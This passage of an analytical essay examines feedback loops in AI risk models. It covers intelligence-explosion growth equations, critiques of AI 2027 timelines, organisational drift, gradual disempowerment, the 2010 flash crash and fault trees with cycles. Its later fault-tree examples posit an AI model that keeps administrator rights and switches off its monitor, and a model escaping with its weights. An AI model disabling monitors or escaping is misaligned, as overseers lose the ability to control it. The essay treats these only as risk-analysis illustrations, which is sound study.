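dA/dt            = A^φ · A^λ = A^(λ+φ)
growth rate of A = (dA/dt) ÷ A = A^(λ+φ−1)
```

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ + φ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

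Many authors write the same condition with a single number, r = λ/(1 − φ). If φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. For example, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.6 sum to 1.2 and give r = 1.5, while 0.4 and 0.4 sum to 0.8 and give r = 0.67. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses r to determine whether progress speeds up once AI has taken over AI research.

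If research labour L grows at a steady 10% a year for long enough, A's growth rate settles at r times 10%. When L depends on A, that growth feeds back into growth in labour, so r is the loop's gain, applied to growth rates. In the microphone example, a gain below 1 made a cough die away, but here it only makes A's growth rate fall towards zero, and A itself never shrinks.

If A starts at 1 and the total exponent is 1.2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵, which becomes infinite at t = 5. With an exponent of 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)⁵, which is 32 at t = 5.

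| Time | Total exponent 0.8 | Total exponent 1 | Total exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

(The unit of time depends on the initial growth rate. If A begins by growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year, one unit is two years and the infinity comes after ten.)

An exponent below 1 isn't reassuring by itself, because software that becomes 32 times as efficient could still be dangerous. Nothing real can become infinite, so an infinity in the solution means that the equation stops applying somewhere before that point. Forethought's model includes a limit on how efficient software can get, and progress slows as A approaches it. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the exponents need not stay constant, so a period of acceleration can end when some input runs short. Sienicki and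 Sienicki list several inputs that could run short, including energy, data and the number of experiments a laboratory can run.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to models with several loops. They label each arrow with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. That loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If past progress also helps directly, with a φ of 0.3, the total is 0.7 and growth slows down. If AI becomes more useful for research, so that the 0.5 rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower the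 total again.

Another objection is that making L proportional to A treats better software as more workers, when a large number of mediocre researchers may never equal one excellent researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that under such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's best-known researchers. The paper therefore has two channels of feedback, which it calls capability (AI can do a larger share of research tasks) and efficiency (AI gets through more work on tasks it can already do).

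### Which loops three AI models close

A growth model closes a loop when it calculates a quantity from its other quantities. The loop stays open if the modeller supplies that quantity as an input, as Murray and colleagues did with AI capability in their cyberattack models.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is the oldest of the three. It is based on "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks involved in improving software and designing chips, and the faster research raises effective compute further. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* notes that Davidson also included rising spending on computing power and partial automation, when AI does only some of the research. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. The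 AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and software then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and that the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. These increase effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks that people are paid to do. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Several things hold this loop back, including the cost of expanding production quickly, limits on energy, and tasks that AI can't yet do.

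In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses investments to maximize people's consumption over time and, in the basic version, foresees the future perfectly. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Real investors compete. They can also be wrong about what AI will be able to do, so users can switch on a module in which the planner is uncertain and learns from results. GATE leaves out data as a separate input, technical progress unrelated to AI, and new kinds of work that might appear as old ones disappear.

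The AI Futures Project's model covers less of the economy and goes into more detail about research. In its first stage, AI gradually takes over coding, which speeds up experiments. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. By the third, AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates through taste alone only if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With the December 2025 version's median settings, taste doesn't improve fast enough, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings get faster.

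This model doesn't close the feedback loop with which many AI threat scenarios start, because computing power follows a path that the modellers set in advance. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a curve relating a company's revenue to its AI's capability, as one way of predicting when AI will take over coding. But in the model, that revenue doesn't buy computers, and AI doesn't design chips or run chip factories.

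The forecasters make up for this by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, gave each simulation a random maximum length for the period between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The maximum was two, five or ten years, or there was no maximum. This shortens the slow simulations, as a hardware loop might, but it can't show how a shortage of chip factories would change the result. Murray and colleagues' experts had a similar problem when they estimated how many attackers a successful attack would attract.

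The August revision also added a delay. Better software raised capability at once in the earlier version, but now the developer has to train a new model first, and very fast growth has become less likely. The change also lets the modellers estimate what a government would achieve by limiting the computing power available for AI development.

The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technology allows, with no government slowing it down. That is a reasonable way to study a reinforcing loop, but it leaves out a balancing loop that matters in a threat scenario, because frightening progress or an accident leads people to restrict further work.

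### The critique of the AI 2027 model

With enough adjustable numbers, a modeller can make a curve fit almost any data. The most detailed version of this criticism concerns an earlier AI Futures Project model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Part of the model extended a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

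In June 2025 a physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code. In one version of the forecast, the time horizon doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time. The doubling times then add up to

```
4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months
```

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. As titotal pointed out, even an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A total exponent above 1 in the growth equation always produces such a date, and doublings that shorten by 10% correspond to an exponent of about 1.15. But the forecasters hadn't derived their curve from feedback in AI research. They added that feedback separately, on top of a curve that was already heading for infinity.

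titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up part of that research by only 3–30%. And titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both passed close to the points. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Six stories about the same data put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

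In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted a bug in the feedback calculation that alone moved their median date by nine months. After they made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of their own, one forecaster's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The backward run for research speed looked much better after the fix, as did the fit of the accelerating curve to past time horizons, though they called the latter luck because they hadn't tested it before publication.

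They also agreed that many curves fit the data. They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI anyway, and that the alternative to a model is "vibes". A critic can at least find the error in an explicit model, as titotal did here by running the code backwards, which was possible only because the forecasters had published it.

When they rebuilt the model in December 2025, they found a more basic mistake. In the old version, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting φ to 1 in the growth equation, so that ideas never become harder to find. Correcting this, together with lowering estimates of how much early AI systems help, delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years. Other changes, such as adding computing power for experiments, brought the total delay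 to about five years for a run with median settings. Most of the revision came from changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI.

The dates have since moved back towards the present. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group predicted this date in three ways, using time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The results were close, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but they had chosen the numbers used in all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

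A better test is to compare a forecast with what happened afterwards. In August 2026, the group graded its own scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a respectable result for a scenario many readers thought absurdly fast, though its account of China was wrong. But the result provides little evidence about the feedback loop, because a forecast can be accurate for the first year or two even with the wrong exponent. In the table of growth curves, exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 give values of 2.5 and 3.1 at time 1, but the values differ by a factor of more than a hundred at time 4. To test the loop itself, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

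A simpler model is less likely to overfit. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. If computing power and software keep growing at current rates, it predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. It doesn't assume fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, so the prediction of very powerful AI within a decade doesn't depend on either assumption. That prediction still requires computing power to keep growing, and a shortage of chips or money would undermine both models.

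titotal's advice is to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project agrees, adding that such plans must also work if AI advances quickly. Simulation can help with this even if nobody knows which curve is right. Take the safety committee again, whose safeguards are adequate as long as the model's true capability is at most 1.5 times its latest test score, which is two months old. Suppose capability follows the growth equation and starts by doubling about every eight months. With a total exponent of 0.8, the two-month delay is always safe. With 1.2, it becomes too long after about three years. If the company instead tests every new version before putting it into use, the committee's score is up to date on both curves.

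## Harm that builds up with no initiating event

The safety committee's delay became dangerous even though nothing had broken and nobody had changed how they worked. Some researchers think serious harm often arises this way. An analyst who looks for the event that set off a disaster will usually find one, but these researchers think a different event would soon have set it off anyway.

### How organisations drift towards accidents

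Rasmussen (1997) makes this case for industrial accidents in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a car ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium, persuaded Rasmussen that the organisations had moved towards an accident over time, under pressure to cut costs, and that the disasters weren't coincidences of independent failures.

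Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers steer away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort, and both push the work towards accidents. This can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe, because people try small changes and keep the ones that save money or effort.

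Departments that take shortcuts get little warning of danger because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. If one department stops checking a valve, nothing visible happens as long as the other layers work. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts other departments have taken, and nobody sees all of them. Steady pressure is enough to cause this drift, even without a reinforcing loop, if the people who should correct it get no signal that it is happening.

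Near the edge, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can release the accident. Suppose that conditions vary from day to day along a bell curve, and that an accident happens when the variation exceeds the safety margin:

| Margin, in standard deviations | Average wait for an accident |
|---|---|
| 4 | 86 years |
| 3 | 2 years |
| 2 | 6 weeks |

The daily variation is the same in every row. At a margin of 2, eliminating a tenth of the dangerous disturbances delays the accident by about five days, while restoring one unit of margin delays it by about two years. This is why Rasmussen thinks that preventing the particular act that triggered an accident achieves little.

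Extra safety margin may not last, because people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counteract cost pressure only while they continue. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise working near it.

A weakness of the argument is that it starts from disasters. Most companies face cost pressure, and a study of the ones that had accidents can't show how many others drifted and then corrected themselves. The argument also doesn't count against trees in general, since Rasmussen's own diagram of the Zeebrugge accident is a causal tree, whose branches include the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule. An analyst can easily draw this tree after the accident, but the people who decided these things worked in separate departments and couldn't see the whole tree beforehand.

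### FRAM and ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to look for such combinations in advance. The analyst starts with the activities that make up normal work and describes each by six aspects. At Zeebrugge in March 1987, the ferry sailed with its bow doors open and 193 people died, so closing those doors is a suitable example:

| Aspect | What the analyst asks | Closing the bow doors |
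|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity? | Loading has finished |
| Output | What does it produce? | Closed doors |
| Precondition | What must be true first? | No vehicle is in the doorway |
| Resource | What does it need or use up? | A crewman at the controls |
| Control | What guides or supervises it? | The ship's standing orders |
| Time | When must it happen? | Before the ship sails |

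The output of one activity can supply any of the other five aspects of another. The analyst links activities this way, then asks how each output normally varies. It might be early, late, missing or imprecise. The next activity may absorb the variation or make it worse.

On the night of the accident, the crewman responsible for closing the bow doors was asleep, and they were left open. The ship was running late, which left less time to check. Under the standing orders, officers reported only problems, so the captain took silence to mean that the ship was ready. The bow was also low because the crew had taken on ballast to reach Zeebrugge's loading ramp. None of these conditions was remarkable on its own, but together they let the sea onto the car deck.

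Unlike a fault tree, FRAM doesn't require the analyst to name the disaster first, and it lets the lines between activities form a loop. For example, a late sailing can tire the crew, which slows the next loading and makes the next sailing late. The "resonance" in FRAM's name is an analogy with physics, where a series of small pushes can build up a large swing. But standard FRAM doesn't give the strength of any connection, so the analyst has to judge whether the variations would add up.

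### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies a similar idea to human extinction or permanent collapse. In its decisive hypothesis, an abrupt act, typically by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. In its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived.

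An imagined world of 2040 illustrates the stages:

- *Perturbation.* Different AI systems cause separate problems, such as convincing fake videos, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
- *Propagation.* The problems spread through systems that depend on one another. The hacked devices form networks that attack power grids, for example.
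- *Cascade.* The problems amplify each other, sometimes in loops. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
- *Transition.* Society crosses a threshold, after which a small push has a large and irreversible effect. In the scenario, a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, people riot and regional conflicts become wars.

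Kasirzadeh's definition therefore does include a triggering event. An analyst could draw a fault tree for the cyberattack, but the tree wouldn't show why the world failed to recover. Both hypotheses also involve feedback loops. Kasirzadeh's superintelligence uses its abilities to acquire computing power, which makes it more capable still. The accumulative hypothesis differs in having many sources of disturbance and a long period in which society grows weaker.

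One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence for an irreversible transition, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

### Loops between the economy, culture and the state

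*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no initiating event. People influence large social systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because those systems need them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who are willing to follow orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that replace people will outcompete those that don't, and those that remain will have less reason to serve human interests.

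Kulveit and colleagues list six links, one in each direction between the economy, culture and the state. The links form several reinforcing loops (the names here are not theirs):

| Loop | One link | The link that closes the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Economy to state: AI companies spend profits on lobbying and donations | State to economy: governments write rules that raise those profits |
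| Taxation | Economy to state: taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, so governments depend less on workers | State to economy: governments do less to protect jobs, and AI replaces more workers |
| Acceptance | Economy to culture: AI companies use media and advertising to make replacing people seem normal | Culture to economy: more customers choose AI, which enriches the companies |
| Persuasion | State to culture: governments use AI to influence what citizens read and believe | Culture to state: citizens find it harder to organise, so governments face less opposition |

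A longer loop runs through all three. Companies' money changes public opinion, voters elect governments that favour automation, and those governments close the loop by removing obstacles to automation. Loops also exist within a single system. If companies expect to automate a job, they train fewer people for it, which makes automating it more necessary.

These systems can restrain one another, as when states regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can also carry harmful influence. They cite the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. They also argue that fixing a problem in one system can make another system's problems worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people without work, it repairs some of the economic damage, but its citizens then depend on it for money while it no longer depends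 on them for revenue.

Three linked systems can be unstable even when any two of them would be stable, so studying them in pairs can miss the instability. Suppose people lose one unit of influence over each of the economy, culture and the state, and each year's loss in a system is 0.6 times the sum of the previous year's losses in the systems linked to it. If only two are linked, such as the economy and the state, the yearly loss in each falls to 0.6, then 0.36, and almost disappears within ten years. If all three are linked, the other two systems each add 0.6 to a system's loss in the first year, so the yearly loss rises to 1.2, then 1.44, and reaches 6.2 after ten years.

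The 0.6 is invented, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the strength of any link. Their best real-world comparison is with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive when workers' taxes provide only part of their income.

### The flash crash of 2010

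Financial markets provide a well-documented example of a feedback loop between automated systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, because systems that adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops. The paper warns that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network, citing, among other studies, one of the stock market crash of May 6, 2010.

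That study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), quotes the timings from the official inquiry by two US regulators. They concern the E-mini, a contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund's computer program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The price has fallen 5.1%. The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders are below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
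| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it started |

In about the same period, more than 300 other shares and funds traded at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but didn't cause it. When the price is about to fall, these computers fill the last buy orders at the current price, so the price falls sooner. As prices become more volatile, these orders run out faster, so the computers act faster. This loop has little effect in a calm market but can worsen a large fall.

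The fund's program could create another feedback loop. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If each contract it sold led to *n* contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would respond by selling 0.09 × *n* more. The loop gain would exceed 1 if *n* were above about 11. The rule could be dangerous even below that figure. Trading volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program could sell nearly eight times as fast just as buyers were disappearing.

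This crash did have an initiating event, an order that the inquiry could time to the minute. The order had such a large effect partly because the market was already volatile and short of buyers, which makes it what Mackie calls an INUS condition of the crash. The market also recovered within the hour, and Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little harm to its ability to allocate resources. The episode shows that automated systems can form a loop too fast for people to stop, but it is poor evidence for a slow, permanent loss of control.

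The balancing loops ran at very different speeds. The exchange's automatic pause took effect at once and lasted five seconds. The regulators' advisory committee published its recommendations in February 2011, nine months after the crash, according to the CFTC's list of the inquiry's documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### What would count against accumulation

Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk has no units on its time axis, and its line zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries. A calm decade might therefore mean that risk is building slowly, and an improvement might be temporary. Kasirzadeh also leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work. It is hard to name an observation that would refute the hypothesis in this general form.

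A related complaint is that the hypothesis is too complex to use for prediction. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it shows people what to monitor, and also recommends system dynamics simulations. The simulations would help only if somebody chose the quantities and thresholds before seeing the results.

Recovery time is one candidate. With a loop gain of 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in four trips round the loop, but with a gain of 0.9 this takes 22. So if AI is bringing society closer to a tipping point, comparable blackouts, bank failures and cyberattacks should take longer and longer to recover from. Faster recovery as AI spread would be evidence against the hypothesis.

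Gradual disempowerment is easier to test because Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring workers' share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that AI produces, and how well voters can still influence policy. If workers' share of income fell sharply in many countries and governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would suggest the taxation loop is weak.

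Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might grow richer while losing influence, and they include a simplified model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages, though reassuring, are therefore compatible with both their theory and its rivals. Testing the theory requires measurements of influence, which are the hardest to make.

### Elections, prices and regulation

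The dispute with critics is mainly about balancing loops. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and depict people as onlookers. In Jedlička's view, people who feel threatened by AI will organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot. Luddites smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Europe's labour protections might also soften a shock that causes a crisis elsewhere.

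Jedlička even thinks the expectation of a dangerous AI could change society enough to prevent one. This is the "social singularity" of the title, and it would make predictions of catastrophe partly self-defeating.

The charge is somewhat too strong. Kasirzadeh writes of society's capacity for self-correction and expects it to weaken. Kulveit and colleagues discuss several balancing loops and give reasons why each might fail:

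- *Elections* let voters replace a government that ignores them, but politicians may come to rely on AI for advice and for writing laws, so that a change of government changes less.
- *Prices* reward companies that make what people want, but only people with money can send that signal, and most earn it by working.
- *Regulation* can limit AI's role, but a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind one that doesn't.

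They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They respond to the prospect of revolt by suggesting that AI could help governments predict and suppress protest. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that suppressing an uprising could strengthen the existing order.

A backlash could still make a large difference. In the example of the three linked systems, suppose losses in the economy provoke voters to take back influence over the state, with the same strength of 0.6. Reversing that one link is enough to stop the growth. The economic loss rises to 1.2 in the first year, falls to 0.72 in the second, and then shrinks by 40% a year. If the backlash came after ten years, the losses would already be six times as large, and fewer workers might be able to strike.

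A backlash can also set off a reinforcing loop instead of a balancing one. Jedlička describes how people whose livelihoods depend on AI might form a bloc against people it has displaced, and how this polarisation can reinforce itself. Jedlička also says that the timing and character of a backlash are hard to predict. A theory that allows resistance to stop AI, delay it or entrench it is at least as hard to refute as the accumulative hypothesis.

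### A threshold as the top event

A fault tree can still represent part of this, if an analyst turns the gradual loss into an event by choosing a threshold. A point of no return suits the method well, because once society has crossed it, it stays crossed. For gradual disempowerment, a tree might look like this:

```
By 2040, voters can no longer reduce AI's role in government  (AND)
|
|-- The state no longer needs people's work  (AND)
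|     most tax revenue comes from AI profits
|     AI does most police and military work
|
|-- Every correction fails  (AND)
      no government that wants to reverse this wins power
      courts do not intervene
      strikes and protests do not work
```

The tree shows that several safeguards must fail together, and that keeping people in the police and army would block this route even if most tax revenue came from AI. This helps people decide which safeguards to protect.

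The probabilities are harder to assign. If each of the three corrections has a 30% chance of failing today and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.027. But a state that no longer needs people's work can more easily ignore strikes, courts and voters. If this raises each chance to 80%, the probability that all three fail rises to 0.51, about nineteen times as high. The tree doesn't represent how the losses in the upper branch weaken the corrections in the lower one.

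Deciding whether the top event has happened also requires a precise definition. For example, "voters can no longer reduce AI's role" might be defined to mean that voters have elected two governments that promised to reduce it and both failed. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question.

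## Does spreading a loop over time rescue the fault tree?

The fault tree for voters losing control over AI in government couldn't represent how a state that no longer needs people's work weakens strikes and courts. An analyst could repair the tree by writing a separate copy of each event for every year. A state that needs fewer workers in 2030 can ignore strikes more easily in 2031, which lets it replace more workers in 2032. Every arrow then runs to a later year, so no path returns to its starting point.

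This technique, called unrolling, gives defenders of fault trees a good reply to their critics, because no event in the real world is among its own causes. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) set out a general theory of causal models that contain loops, and even they hold that the underlying processes are acyclic over time. On their account, loops appear when a model describes only the state a process settles into, or only approximates how the process changes over time.

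### Putting the history into the tree

The model's administrator rights and its switched-off monitor are a good test, because an ordinary fault tree could not tell two histories apart. R again means that the model has the rights, and M that the monitor is off. An engineer can grant the rights by mistake (r), and the monitor can crash by itself (m). The flaw that returns the rights (g) and the model's readiness to switch off the monitor (e) last all year. With dates, the equations are

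```
R(today) = r(today) OR (g AND M(yesterday))
M(today) = m(today) OR (e AND R(today))
```

Only one of the two links has a delay, but one delay is enough. In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, Kraus (2026) applies the same rule to materials that weaken under load. Damage reduces stress, stress drives damage, and damage may also make the material relax faster, which changes the strain that drives damage. A static acyclic diagram can't represent these loops, but a time-indexed one can if every loop includes at least one time lag.

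Replacing M(Monday) by its own causes gives

```
R(Tuesday) = r(Tuesday)
             OR (g AND m(Monday))
             OR (g AND e AND r(Monday))
             OR (g AND e AND M(Sunday))
```

The third line contains the history that the ordinary tree lacked, because Monday's mistake is now a basic event. The last line contains the starting state, which the analyst has to know from somewhere else, like the arbitrary term m in Matsuoka's fuel cell.

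The dates can greatly change the answer. Suppose the flaw exists, the model is ready, and the monitor is running on 1 January and never crashes by itself. Each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an engineer grants the rights by mistake, and somebody always corrects the mistake the next morning. Under the usual rule for breaking loops, the probability that the model has the rights on 31 December is 0.1%, because only a mistake on that day counts. In the unrolled tree, a mistake on any day is enough, so the probability is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

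So unrolling the loop over time does rescue the fault tree for yes-or-no events, at least logically. An analyst who knows the starting state and the delays can build a proper tree with minimal cut sets and probabilities.

### Dynamic Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network must also spread a loop over time to represent it, which makes it a dynamic Bayesian network. *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018), a survey of ways to work out which genes switch others on and off, explains that each node in a dynamic Bayesian network represents a gene's activity at a particular time. Arrows connect only nodes from different times, so the network is acyclic but can still include feedback.

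In the earlier phishing example, many criminals using a tool (T) made it more likely that its makers kept improving it (I), and continued improvement made it more likely that many criminals used it. Multiplying the two tables gave probabilities that added up to 1.64. The tables can still be reconciled, because exactly one set of probabilities agrees with both. It is the same set the example had before the return arrow was added: 0.45 for both T and I, 0.45 for neither, and 0.05 for each of the mixed cases.

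The numbers above were consistent by luck. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that a loop of yes-or-no variables may have one consistent set of probabilities, none, or infinitely many. Suppose a tool nobody is improving is popular with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the other numbers stay the same. The table for I still implies that popularity multiplies the odds of improvement by 81, but the table for T now implies that improvement multiplies the odds of popularity by 21. These multipliers must be equal in any single set of probabilities, so no set fits. If each variable instead copies the other, every mixture of "both" and "neither" fits, as with the rights and the monitor before anyone adds dates.

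Giving each event a date avoids the contradiction. If improvement this month depends on popularity this month, and popularity next month depends on improvement this month, the probability that the tool is popular settles at 0.69 whatever the starting point. Baier and colleagues prove that unfolding a loop in this way and following it indefinitely always yields at least one answer, provided one accepts a long-run average when the process never settles. The crude thermostat that was on exactly when it was off is now on at every other step, so it is on half the time.

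The calculated probability depends on where the analyst puts the delay. In the phishing example, the long-run probability that the tool is both popular and improving in a given month is 0.62 if popularity comes first within the month, and 0.59 if improvement does. This small gap comes purely from the choice of order. Baier and colleagues warn that an artificial notion of time can produce spurious results. Their example is an expert system that combines medical studies. Fever may make a Covid-19 infection more likely, and Covid-19 causes fever. If some of the studies didn't record which came first, the analyst must either drop them or invent an order.

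Software can easily add a time delay to a loop without any information about timing. *Deriving a Stationary Dynamic Bayesian Network from a Logic Program* describes an algorithm that adds arrows to a network one at a time. Whenever an arrow would close a loop, the algorithm redraws it to start in the previous time step. The resulting network is acyclic, but its delays come from the order in which the algorithm added the arrows, and nobody has measured them.

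### Solving a loop without dates

An analyst can also leave the loop in place and solve its equations. Bongers and colleagues study structural causal models, in which an equation gives each variable's value in terms of other variables and random outside disturbances. If the diagram has no loops, there is always exactly one solution. With loops, there may instead be many solutions or none. For example, x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ are true whenever the two variables are equal, but no values satisfy both x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁.

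Their condition for a unique solution is close to a restatement of the problem. For all values of the outside disturbances, apart from a set with probability zero, the equations must have exactly one solution. In a loop with gain g and a steady outside push e, for example, the equation is

```
x = g·x + e,   so   x = e / (1 − g)   unless g = 1
```

For a gain below 1, this is the microphone's steady hum. But with a push of 1, a gain of 1.05 also gives a unique solution, which is −20. That would mean pushing the quantity up by 1 leaves it 20 lower, yet when the loop runs forward from zero, the quantity rises without limit. −20 is the correct solution to the equation, since it is the one value at which the loop would stand still, but the process never reaches it.

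The analyst of a threat scenario therefore has to know that the loop settles, not only that it has a unique solution. *Causal discovery for linear cyclic models with latent variables* (Hyttinen, 2010) assumes that loops settle. For a single loop, this means the gain lies between −1 and 1. The assumption has to hold for the original model and for every version of it produced by an intervention.

Interventions need that extra care because they can remove a model's solution. Suppose a reinforcing loop has a gain of exactly 1, and a regulator's response subtracts 0.2. The combined gain is 0.8, so under a steady push of 1, x settles at 5. If someone then holds the regulator's response at zero, the equation becomes x = x + 1, which has no solution, and x rises by 1 on every trip round the loop. Bongers and colleagues give examples in which an intervention removes a model's solution, and another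 in which a second intervention restores it. They call a model "simple" if every subset of its variables has a unique solution given the rest. Such a model keeps a unique solution under any intervention that fixes some variables, even if it contains loops.

These models are a convenient shortcut for markets, thermostats and other processes that usually settle, because one equation replaces hundreds of dated copies. They are least useful for runaway loops, which worry people most.

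### INUS conditions can run in circles

Fault trees ban loops, but Mackie's definition of a cause does not. The model has its rights (R) if and only if "(M and g) or r" is true, and the monitor is off (M) if and only if "(R and e) or m" is true. The rights and the switched-off monitor are therefore INUS conditions of each other.

Such circles are everywhere. Mackie points out that if A is at least an INUS condition of P, then P is at least an INUS condition of A, as long as some condition is both necessary and sufficient for A. In the weights tree, the top event, the weights leaving the servers, was (A AND B) OR (C AND D), where A is the stolen login and C AND D is the model's escape. If the weights have left and the model didn't escape, then within the tree an intruder must have obtained a login. Those two facts are together sufficient for the stolen login, and neither is sufficient alone.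 By the definition, the leak is therefore at least an INUS condition of the login theft that led to it.

Nobody would say that the leak caused the stolen login. The formula for an INUS condition leaves out the direction of causation, which Mackie treats as a further ingredient called causal priority. Causal priority differs from coming first in time, because causes that come after their effects are at least conceivable. But Mackie thinks they don't occur, so dates can normally show the direction of causation. In an unrolled tree, Monday's switched-off monitor can therefore be a cause of Tuesday's rights, and those rights can be a cause of Tuesday's switched-off monitor, without changing Mackie's analysis of each cause.

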